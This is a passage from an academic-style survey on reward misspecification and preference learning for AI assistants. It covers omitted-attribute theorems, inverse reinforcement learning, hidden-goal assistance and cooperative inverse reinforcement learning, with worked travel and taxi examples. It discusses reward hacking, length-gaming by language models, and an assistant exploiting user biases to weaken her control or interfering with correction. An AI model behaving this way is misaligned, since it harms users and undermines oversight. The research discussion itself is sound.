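- The reward is continuous and always rises with each attribute it includes.
- The assistant pushes the reward to its highest possible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.
- For any utility level, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set, which means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
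- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If these conditions hold, the assistant eventually drives the user's utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. The fifth condition, compactness, is also necessary for such a guarantee. A simpler theorem shows that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

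A taxi with two attributes, speed and comfort, shows how the theorem works. Let 0 stand for a normal level of each, and suppose that the two levels can add up to at most 0. The passenger's utility is

U = −2^(−speed) − 2^(−comfort)

so each further step below normal roughly doubles the harm. The designer rewards speed alone.

| Speed | Comfort | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
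| 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The reward helps at first, because the taxi had been too slow and the passenger gains from a little more speed. After that, pursuing the same reward makes her worse off with every step. If comfort cannot fall below −1, her utility stops falling at −2.5, which is no worse than where it started. The theorem's unlimited loss therefore requires an omitted attribute that can fall very low.

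Compactness also matters. If the passenger's utility were simply speed plus comfort, she could give up any amount of comfort for the same amount of speed and be no worse off. The set of states she finds acceptable would then extend without limit, and a reward for speed alone need not harm her. Most people would not keep making that trade indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness follows if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero.

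Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility was the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares could not exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the reward, and each pair eventually left the user worse off than at the start.

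### Which premise fails

Both theorems are correct. They don't conflict because the later model violates structural alignment, a condition of the earlier result. The taxi can reduce the passenger's comfort, but its reward has no feature that reflects the change. Shapiro's solution would be to add comfort, or every action that affects it, to the reward, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the designer can never include all L attributes.

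Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also skip the second step of the construction. Suppose the taxi never wastes comfort, so that comfort always equals the negative of speed and can be computed from it. Setting the reward to the passenger's expected utility then gives −2^(−speed) − 2^(speed), which is highest at normal speed and falls on either side. A taxi with this reward would stop accelerating in time, even though comfort isn't one of its features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow only rewards that keep rising with speed, so their theorem applies to a designer who rewards a good thing without limit, and it doesn't show that every reward with few features is harmful.

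The task then determines whether a designer should expect success or disaster. For a taxi on a known route, a short list of features may cover nearly everything the passenger cares about. An assistant that can send messages, spend money and change files has many more ways to affect its user, and the reward function needs a feature or a reliable proxy for each one.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a later paper, summarizes the theorem as giving conditions under which every reward that misses one attribute is catastrophic. It also cites a 2022 result about "unhackable" pairs of reward functions, in which raising one function can never lower the other. In Markov decision processes, essentially no pair of different reward functions is unhackable. This kind of result shows that harm is possible, but not that it is inevitable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)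 writes the true goal G as the sum of a measured quantity M and a discrepancy ξ, then examines what happens when M is very high. As M rises, the expected value of G falls to its minimum in the "strong" case and rises to its maximum in the "no Goodhart" case. Knowing that a reward is imperfect is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, because the discrepancy may or may not grow at the extremes.

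### Limiting the assistant or revising the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to avoid the loss. One is to prevent the assistant from changing the omitted attributes. If the reward equals the user's utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, any gain in reward is an equal gain in her utility. In Shapiro's terms, this restores structural alignment by narrowing what the assistant can affect, without adding features to its reward. But this restriction may leave the assistant with little it can do. If the taxi starts at speed −1 and comfort 1 and must keep comfort unchanged, it cannot speed up. In practice, the designer also has to prevent changes to many attributes he hasn't identified.

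The other remedy is for the user to review the assistant's work at regular intervals and change its reward or switch it off. Reviews have no value in the worst case, because the assistant could destroy something she cares about for a tiny gain in reward, so the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. Reviews become useful if the assistant is efficient, meaning roughly that it reduces the attributes that the reward omits only as far as its gains in reward require.

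The user should then reward the J attributes that currently offer her the most benefit per unit of resource. In the taxi example, this means rewarding speed at the start, when speed is −1 and comfort is 1. Once both reach 0, they offer equal benefits and she should stop. Small enough steps guarantee an improvement, as long as the assistant changes the world slowly compared with how quickly she reacts and never interferes with her ability to correct it.

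Combining the two methods works even better. If each round rewards the attributes with the most and the least benefit per unit and holds all the others fixed, the process converges to the best state for the user. But to choose those attributes, she has to compare all L of them, including the ones that were too hard to put in the reward. She still has to do the work of assessment, spread over many smaller questions about the current situation.

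Icarus settles all preferences at design time, so Shapiro and Gervasio also wanted more contact with the user. They proposed combining it with interfaces that learn from a user's decisions, such as INCA, a scheduling assistant for hazardous-material accidents. INCA shows the user several candidate schedules and adjusts the weights of its utility function based on the one she selects.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

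*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison between reward functions and incomplete contracts to large language models. It defines a contract as a pair (a, r), where a is what the model does and r is a function that scores each combination of a prompt and an output.

As with other reward functions, nobody can write a complete one. A rule against "harmful bias", for example, doesn't define "harmful" or "bias", and both depend on context. A model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to write long ones, because length raises the score even when it doesn't help the user. Like the gap between the cars, length goes with good results in the examples that people judged, but the connection weakens once a system starts to optimize for it.

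Contracts between people have the same gaps, and social norms, markets and courts help to fill them. Stańczak and colleagues suggest giving language models access to similar resources. For instance, a system that recommends evening activities should not suggest a bar where alcohol is prohibited, even without an instruction to avoid it. Access to these resources could reduce the number of explicit assessments, but only if the norms match what the particular user wants.

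The analogy is weaker on consent. A worker can turn down a contract that asks too much of him. According to Stańczak and colleagues, a language model implicitly rejects its contract when training fails to produce the desired output, but that looks more like a failure of optimisation than a refusal. LaCroix makes a related distinction between human agents, who have their own values, and artificial agents, whose "values" are the objectives that people program.

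Some researchers have formalised the analogy mathematically. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the earlier account by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly conceptual, and poses an optimisation problem in which the principal chooses a reward by anticipating the model's response. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economists' finding that agents shift their effort towards tasks that the principal can measure. It argues that this finding is well suited to AI because the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. A designer can see which features a hand-written reward includes, but can't tell from the reward alone which features it should have included.

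LaCroix also argues that an assistant with a perfectly specified objective can still fail to be aligned if people cannot monitor or verify what it does. Shapiro's guarantee seems to imply the opposite, since an assistant that maximises the right reward needs no supervision. The two positions are largely compatible, because to know that the reward is right, the user has to rely on the designer's choice of features and on thousands of assessments that she may never see.

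In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a more efficient way to check an agent's alignment, a kind of "driver's test" that uses as few queries as possible. The result would depend on how the queries are worded. If they described traffic to the taxi only by the gap between the cars, gentle and hard braking would look the same, and a taxi that makes its passengers ill could pass.

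## Learning what the user wants from choices and actions

Suppose the user books her own trip and knows that the flight arrives early with probability 0.7. If she takes the train, a slow arrival must be worth at least 0.7 to her. An assistant that sees the booking learns as much as it would from asking about the lottery at p = 0.7, and she spends no time on an interview. But the assistant can't choose the question. It has to interpret whatever she does, which requires a theory of how her preferences lead to her actions.

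### Adjusting weights after each choice

INCA, the scheduling assistant for hazardous-material accidents, learned from choices that its users had to make anyway. Gervasio, Iba and Langley (1999), in *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance*, gave it a linear utility function, a weighted sum of a schedule's attributes, and sought weights that would rank any two schedules as the user would. In each round, the user chose from a new set of candidate schedules, until she accepted one. Picking one schedule out of five supplied four comparisons, one with each schedule she passed over. Developers of current AI systems train reward models on the same kind of comparison.

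INCA learned with a modified perceptron, a simple algorithm that corrects its weights when they give the wrong answer. In the basic version, nothing changes if the weights already rank the chosen option above the rejected one. Otherwise the weights w move by a step of size η:

w ← w + η (x_chosen − x_rejected)

where x is the list of an option's attributes.

Expected utility also has this linear form if the attributes are the probabilities of the outcomes and the weights are their utilities. Suppose the assistant starts with weights of 1 for early arrival, 0.65 for slow arrival and 0 for a missed meeting. It scores the train at 0.65 and the flight at 0.70, but the user picks the train. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.93, 0.75 and −0.03, so the train now scores 0.75 and the flight 0.64. When the weights are rescaled so that early arrival is 1 and a missed meeting is 0, the value of a slow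 arrival has risen from 0.65 to 0.81.

Her choice showed only that the value is at least 0.7. The estimate of 0.81 depends on the starting weights and the step size, and a step of 0.2 would have raised it to 0.99. The algorithm also doesn't track the uncertainty in its estimates, and an accidental click moves the weights as far as a deliberate choice does.

INCA's users could also steer the search. A user could ask for a better schedule, or name a hazard and specify the action, start time, duration and resources for dealing with it. Shapiro and Gervasio report that INCA learned faster from the more detailed guidance. However, the 1999 experiment used four types of synthetic user, which differed in their utility functions and level of advice. It therefore tested whether INCA could learn from simulated choices, but not how well a weighted sum describes a real emergency planner.

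### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how to recover a reward function from a series of decisions, such as a traveller's, in which each one makes sense only in light of those that follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward function, whereas the inverse problem starts with the policy and the rest of the Markov decision process and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises.

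Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, and let V^π(s) be the expected discounted reward from following the observed policy π from state s onwards. The immediate reward is then the same whatever the user does next, so an action is optimal if it leads to the best expected future. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) for every state s and action a

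V^π is a linear function of the rewards, so every action the user rejects gives one linear inequality on them.

Many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy optimal. Adding a bonus for reaching the station also leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the traveller loses the bonus when she leaves, plus enough extra to offset the discounting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. More data from the same situation can't remove this ambiguity.

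Ng and Russell gave three algorithms. The first covers a finite table of rewards, the second a linear reward function over a possibly infinite set of states, and the third the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. To choose among the rewards that fit, they suggested picking one that maximizes the observed policy's advantage over the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently.

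The reward with the largest margin isn't necessarily the most plausible one. In the travel example, the train booking is consistent with any value from 0.7 to 1 for a slow arrival. The margin over the flight is largest at 1, which would mean that the user doesn't mind a slow arrival at all.

In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001), Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit instead used probabilities to choose among possible utility functions. According to *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (2005), a student report by Hansen, Lok and Poulsen at Aalborg University, the method represents the user's problem as a decision tree and assumes that each decision she makes has a higher expected utility than the alternatives. These inequalities define a region of possible utility functions, which the method searches for one that is likely under a given prior. That prior could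 be the density that Chajewska and Koller learned from other people's answers.

Hansen and his colleagues had built a similar program, FLUF, that needs no prior. It picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the region. With one unknown utility, the region is the interval from 0.7 to 1, and its centre is 0.85.

The three rules agree about the booking the assistant has seen, but they can disagree about the next one. Suppose the airline improves its service, and the flight now arrives early with probability 0.88:

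| Rule | Value of a slow arrival | Next booking |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 1 | Train |
| Centre of the region | 0.85 | Flight |
| Prior with patient and hurried users only | 0.9 | Train |

The prior gives the right answer for the patient user, but it would mislead an assistant whose user really valued a slow arrival at 0.85.

Decisions the user never gets to make cause a further difficulty. In the prenatal problem, a woman who receives a normal test result doesn't show what she would have decided after an abnormal one, yet the value of her first choice depends on that decision. FLUF loosens its inequalities to allow for anything she might have done, so the region they define includes utility functions that can't explain her behaviour. Over 30 runs of 200 observations each, FLUF's accuracy levelled off at about 80% on cases it had already seen. Hansen and colleagues improved accuracy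 and sped up learning by guessing the missing decisions from the observed ones.

Other researchers estimate the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, rather than choosing one at this stage. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe the field's turn to this approach in *Offline Inverse RL*. An assistant could use such a set as the C in minimax regret.

### Users who usually take the better action

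Strict inequalities do not allow for mistakes in the user's choices. If a traveller takes the train on Monday and the flight on Tuesday, on the same terms, only a value of exactly 0.7 fits both choices. Otherwise the assistant has to conclude that her preferences changed between the two days.

A common remedy is to assume that the user is noisily rational. She usually takes the better action, and she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

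P(a | s, u) = exp(β Q(s, a, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, u))

Here Q(s, a, u) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, if her utility function is u. The sum runs over all the actions available to her. The number β measures how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing it.

| β | Patient user takes the train | Hurried user takes the flight |
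|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The hurried user is the more reliable of the two because he loses more from a wrong ticket.

Actions other than bookings can also provide evidence. Suppose users who prefer the train open the timetable with probability 0.8, while others open it with probability 0.3. At β = 10, this is how people would behave if opening it were worth about 0.14 more than not opening it to a patient user, and about 0.08 less to a hurried one. The assistant starts with even odds and sees the user open the timetable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is patient is now

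(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The mean value of a slow arrival rises from 0.65 to 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.4 ≈ 0.76. This is above 0.7, so the assistant switches from the flight to the train. If she had left the timetable closed, the mean would have fallen to about 0.51, and the assistant would have kept the flight.

Before it looks, the assistant expects this observation to raise the value of its booking from 0.70 to 0.735. A truthful answer to the lottery question would raise it to 0.80, but the user would have to answer. The assistant can also observe first and then decide whether to ask. If she opens the timetable, there is still a 27% chance that the train is wrong for her, so a truthful answer is worth another 0.082. If she doesn't open it, the answer is worth only 0.044. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the assistant should ask only if she opens the timetable.

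The formula multiplies β by differences in utility, so behaviour depends only on the product. A careful user with weak preferences can therefore act just like a careless user with strong ones. If the assistant doubles the patient candidate's utilities and leaves β at 10, it will expect her to take the train 98% of the time instead of 88%. The assistant can infer the right scale from her actual error rate only if it already knows how careful she is.

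Watching the user in different situations helps. Cao and colleagues study people whose choices are similarly random in part, and show that seeing the same person act under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. In the travel example, an assistant could watch her choose between the train and flights with various chances of arriving early. Each flight is in effect a standard gamble at a different value of p, but if she always travels the same route, the assistant will never see these choices.

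### Helping before the assistant knows the goal

An assistant often has to act while the user is still showing what she wants. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled this situation in 2007 and worked out the theory more fully in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). Their hidden-goal Markov decision process has these parts:

- a set of states S and a finite set of possible goals G
- the user's actions A and the assistant's actions A′, which usually include doing nothing
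- a transition function T and a reward function R, both of which may depend on the goal
- the user's policy π(a | s, g), the probability that she takes action a in state s if her goal is g
- the probabilities I_S and I_G of the starting states and goals

At the start of an episode, the user adopts a goal and keeps it to the end. She and the assistant then take turns to act. The assistant sees the state of the world and her actions, but not her goal, and tries to maximise the total reward from her point of view. After each of her actions, it multiplies the probability of every goal g by π(a | s, g) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the timetable calculation with goals in place of utility functions.

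The model is a POMDP in which the only hidden thing is a goal that never changes, but Fern and colleagues proved that it is still hard to solve in the worst case. Deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic effect. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. For ordinary POMDPs with deterministic actions, the same question is NP-complete, which most researchers believe to be easier. The hidden-goal model is harder because the user's behaviour can be random.

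To prove this, Fern and colleagues turned a logic problem into an assistance problem. The user and the assistant take turns setting true-or-false variables, and the user sets hers by tossing a coin. Her goal is one clause of a long formula, and the assistant earns a reward only if that clause ends up true. The assistant can be sure of success only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete. Fern and colleagues consider this quite unlike realistic assistance, because the user gives no clue to her goal until it is too late.

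They therefore defined a restricted class, helper-action models, in which the user is easier to help. Each of her actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she may be about to walk through. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if she takes the matching action immediately afterwards. She can manage well on her own but accepts help whenever it suits her goal, and unwanted help does not hinder her. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple policy comes close. The assistant tracks the goals consistent with everything she has done and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probability.

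An assistant that knew the goal would never make an offer she rejects, so the simple policy's regret equals the number of rejected offers. Each rejection at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals. Suppose the assistant offers help with action a and she does b instead. Her choice rules out the goals that suit a and any that don't suit b. If the goals that suit a had at least half the probability, at most half remains. If they had less than half, so did the goals that suit b, because the assistant offered the more probable action.

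After n rejections, the list therefore holds at most 2⁻ⁿ of the initial probability. The true goal g is still on it, so

P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means that n ≤ log₂(1/P(g))

Averaged over all goals, the right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which is at most log₂|G|, where |G| is the number of goals. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the user rejects at most nine offers, however long the task is. In some problems, no policy can keep the average number of rejections below half of log₂|G|.

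If the assistant knows nothing about the goals, it can treat them as equally likely, and the limit of log₂|G| then holds for every user. A bad prior does far less harm here than in the ticket example, because the user can ignore a wrong offer and carry on. But the proof assumes that every action she takes suits her goal, and a single mistake would make the assistant rule out her true goal.

### Doors, recipes and folders

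Real users do slip, so Fern and colleagues used a softer method in their experiments. The assistant starts with the noisy-rationality formula as its guess about the user's policy and adjusts the guess as it sees her habits. It scores each of its actions by

Σ P(g) Q_g(s, a)

where Q_g(s, a) is the value of the action if the goal is g. This score treats the goal as if it will become clear after one more step, so it gives no credit to actions that only gather information. Boutilier's shortcut for valuing queries had a similar flaw. It matters less here, because the user's ordinary actions often reveal her goal without any questions.

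Twelve graduate students in computer science tried the assistant in two games. In the doorman game, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch a resource such as wood, food or gold, and the assistant tries to open the right door before each move. In the kitchen game, the player cooks one of eight dishes. The assistant can open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but it can't pour, because pouring is irreversible. Some versions of the assistant also used rollouts, which simulate how the user would continue after each possible action.

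| Game and method | Actions without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, fixed model of the user | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, fixed model with rollouts | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, fixed model only | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The figures without help count the actions an ideal player would need alone, so comparing against them probably understates the saving for real people. In the doorman game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25% of the actions, and one that was given the goal would have saved 78%. Students said they liked that the assistant tolerated roundabout routes, and it saved about half the actions even on those.

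In simulations of the doorman game, looking further ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time needed for each action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen simulations, looking further ahead made no significant difference.

A third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. An existing program, the folder predictor, suggested three folders for each request and never revised its suggestions. It considered only folders the user had visited before and the folders above them. The new assistant considered every folder and made fresh suggestions after each response.

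| Average clicks per request | One set of suggestions | Revised suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Folders used before | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The Windows default took 2.6 clicks, so most of the improvement came from the older program. The new assistant reduced the number by a further 10%. The file requests were real, but the clicks came from a simulated user who accepted every suggestion that shortened her path. A person who overlooks a useful suggestion would gain less.

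### What a goal leaves out

In these experiments, a goal is a place to reach or a dish to finish, and the only other thing that counts is the number of steps. The patient and the hurried traveller have the same goal under this definition, to get to the meeting. An assistant could infer that goal with certainty and still not know which ticket to book, because it wouldn't know how much a slow arrival matters compared with the risk of missing the meeting.

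The formal definition is more general because it lets the reward depend on the goal in any way. A designer could treat "patient" and "hurried" as two goals, each with its own utilities. The calibration problem would then return, because the assistant's score averages values across goals. Fern and colleagues avoid this by measuring everything in actions or clicks. A click provides a common unit if it is equally annoying whatever folder the user wants. Their simpler idea of a goal leaves out trade-offs but makes averaging easier to justify.

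The assistant also needs the full list of goals in advance. Fern and colleagues don't see how it could learn the list by watching, because goals, unlike actions, can't be observed directly. The list is easy to write down when the goals are folders. But if the list contains eight dishes and a cook wants to invent a ninth, the assistant will help her poorly, because it treats everything she does as evidence that she is making one of the eight.

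A user's behaviour can indicate whether she wants help at all, as well as what her goal is. Hui and Boutilier's *Who's Asking For Help* describes a word-completion assistant that estimates how frustrated and needy she is at the moment, and how distractible and independent she tends to be. It uses signs such as rapid mouse clicks, erased text and pauses. A pause may mean that she is stuck or that something has distracted her, so the assistant assigns a probability to each explanation. It then weighs the benefit of a suggestion against how much it would disrupt her. Hui and Boutilier estimated the model's parameters from 45 users, but only four people took part in the usability test, and they call the results preliminary.

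Fern and colleagues also assume that the user acts without considering what the assistant believes, so their model leaves out users who act to teach the assistant.

### When mistakes follow a pattern

Noisy rationality assumes that people make mistakes at random around the best choice. Suppose the hurried user wrongly believes the flight has only a 0.3 chance of arriving early. He compares 0.3 with the 0.4 that a slow arrival is worth to him, and at β = 10 he takes the train 73% of the time. The assistant assumes he knows the true figure, 0.7, so it expects a hurried user to take the train only 5% of the time and a patient one 88%.

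If the assistant starts with even odds, a single train booking raises the probability that he is patient to 0.95, and a second raises it to 0.997. The assistant will then book trains for him, each of which lowers his expected utility by 0.3. Further observation won't correct the mistake. He takes the flight about one time in four, but his train bookings outweigh this evidence, and the assistant becomes more and more certain of the wrong answer.

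The assistant can do better if it allows for the bias. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a patient user, a hurried user, and a hurried user who misjudges the flight. After one train booking, the probability that the user is patient is only 0.53. The mean value of a slow arrival is then about 0.67, so the assistant books the flight, which is right for him.

The assistant can still barely tell from his bookings whether the user is patient or misinformed, since he would usually take the train either way. A question about a lottery with a stated chance of 0.7 would distinguish the two cases, because his answer wouldn't depend on what he believes about the airline.

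Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any method for inferring a reward needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that this relationship is very complex in people. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, summarise earlier work on whether an observer can learn a person's biases and reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't always separate the two. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a bias can make behaviour more informative about the reward, but that a wrong model of the bias can lead to poor inferences.

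De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that tries to learn both during a single task, which is what they mean by "zero-shot". Fern's assistant could learn a user's habits over many episodes because it observed which goal she reached each time. An architect designing a house for a new client has no record of past episodes for an assistant to learn from.

Their assistant gives advice, and the user decides whether to take it. Its model of her has two steps. She first chooses an action a by the noisy-rationality rule. She then considers the suggested action a′ and switches to it with probability

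P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

where β₂ measures how reliably she compares the two. Q depends on the parameters of her reward function and on those of her biases, so it reflects the problem as she sees it. Every time she accepts or rejects advice, the assistant updates its probabilities for both sets of parameters. It plans ahead as well, because advice that different kinds of user would treat differently tells it more about her.

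In the first experiment, simulated users each planned a day trip by choosing among 100 sights. The value of a trip depended on the user's interests and on the admission prices. About half of the users had an anchoring bias, a reluctance to change an existing plan very much, and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. When such a user rejects a distant museum, an assistant that ignores anchoring may conclude that she dislikes museums.

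De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistant with others that learn the user's preferences and then make decisions for her. Over 75 runs, their assistant, giving only advice, produced better trips than any of these methods once the user had taken 18 actions. A version that could also change the plan itself did so from the eighth action. Versions that assumed everyone had the anchoring bias, or that nobody did, performed significantly worse after 11 actions than the version that inferred whether the user had it.

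The second experiment concerned a business that decides how much of three products to make. Its simulated managers replaced uncertain demand with a single estimate, which was too high if they were optimists and too low if they were pessimists. The table gives the average discounted reward over 20 runs of 50 steps:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then automation | 165.6 |
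| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 |

Here too, an assistant that inferred the bias did better than versions that assumed optimism, pessimism or no bias.

In the day-trip experiment, De Peuter and Kaski found that their assistant estimated the reward slightly more accurately than the alternatives, but they judged the difference too small to account for its advantage over automation. They attribute more of the advantage to the user's freedom to ignore bad advice, which also limits the damage from a wrong guess in helper-action models. A bias that makes people accept bad advice would weaken this protection.

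The simulated users followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. The assistant had to estimate how strong a bias was, but its model already specified what form the bias could take. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model of the user is wrong, and they think a perfect model of a person is unlikely. A designer must also decide what counts as a bias, since a traveller who refuses to add a distant museum may simply dislike walking. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model could exploit a user's biases to weaken her control.

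## The user as a second player

Suppose the patient user books today's trip herself and the assistant will book the next ten. She values a slow arrival by train at 0.9, but today's flight is unusually reliable and arrives early with probability 0.92, so it is slightly better even for her. If she takes the flight, she looks much like a hurried traveller. An assistant that starts with even odds on whether she is patient, and expects noisily rational choices at β = 10, lowers the probability that she is patient to 0.36. It then books ordinary flights for her, each worth 0.2 less to her than the train. If she takes the train today, she loses 0.02, but the assistant raises the probability to 0.99 and books the train for all ten trips.

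A user who knows the assistant is learning therefore has a reason to behave differently from one who acts as if she were alone. This reason is missing from the hidden-goal models.

### A game with one payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the user a player in her own right. Their model, CIRL for short, is the basic form of what researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of:

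- S, the states of the world
- A^H and A^R, the actions available to the user and to the assistant
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), a single reward function that applies to both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of the starting state and of θ
- γ, the discount factor

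Both players know P₀, but only the user sees the actual θ, which never changes. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The assistant's payoff depends on θ, so it has a reason to learn θ from the user's actions, and the user has a reason to help it learn. The designer doesn't need to reward teaching or learning separately.

The assistant's objective is always to maximise the user's reward. This avoids a problem with copying a reward function inferred from behaviour. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, but if it copied her reward function, it might try to get coffee for itself.

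### From two players to a POMDP

An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. When two players share a payoff but see different things, the general algorithms for finding such a pair take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier to solve because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the user a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. It then updates its beliefs about θ from the user's action. This problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. It has an optimal solution in which the assistant's action depends only on the state and its belief about θ, and the user's action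 depends only on those two things and θ itself.

The number of rules can still be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the number of user types. If the user is either patient or hurried and can either open the timetable or leave it closed, there are four possible rules, but with 20 types of user there are over a million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor without losing optimality. Because the user has full information, their method can find her best action for each θ separately. It also works for users who are not fully rational.

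### Why a good demonstration may not be expert play

Apprenticeship is a special case of CIRL in which the user first demonstrates and the robot then works alone. The robot learns nothing more about θ in the second phase, so its best policy is to maximise reward for the mean θ, just as Chajewska and colleagues' program acted on mean utilities.

In an example from the CIRL paper, a user and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The user can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

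An expert who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, takes the mean, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. For a user with θ = 0.49, this is a poor result:

| Demonstration | Value of her items | Robot's response | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
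| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The user gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas the expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. An expert demonstration may therefore not be the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on a robot that moves around a grid. A simulated user steered the robot for the first half of the time, after which the robot started from a random position and steered itself. The reward depended on either three or ten features of each location. The robot estimated the reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes noisy rationality. The teaching demonstration maximised

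φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path τ. The first term is the path's reward. The second penalises paths whose features differ from φ_θ, the totals that the robot would expect to see if θ were true. The number η sets how much reward the user will give up to communicate.

On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teacher visited both. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching beat expert play on all three measures: the robot's lost reward, the error in its estimated reward, and the difference between the behaviour predicted from the true and estimated rewards (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics don't show how much reward a user would gain. The experiment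 also involved no people, so it doesn't show whether users would teach well.

A further test varied how rational the robot expected the user to be. Teaching worked best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best path.

### When the players use different codes

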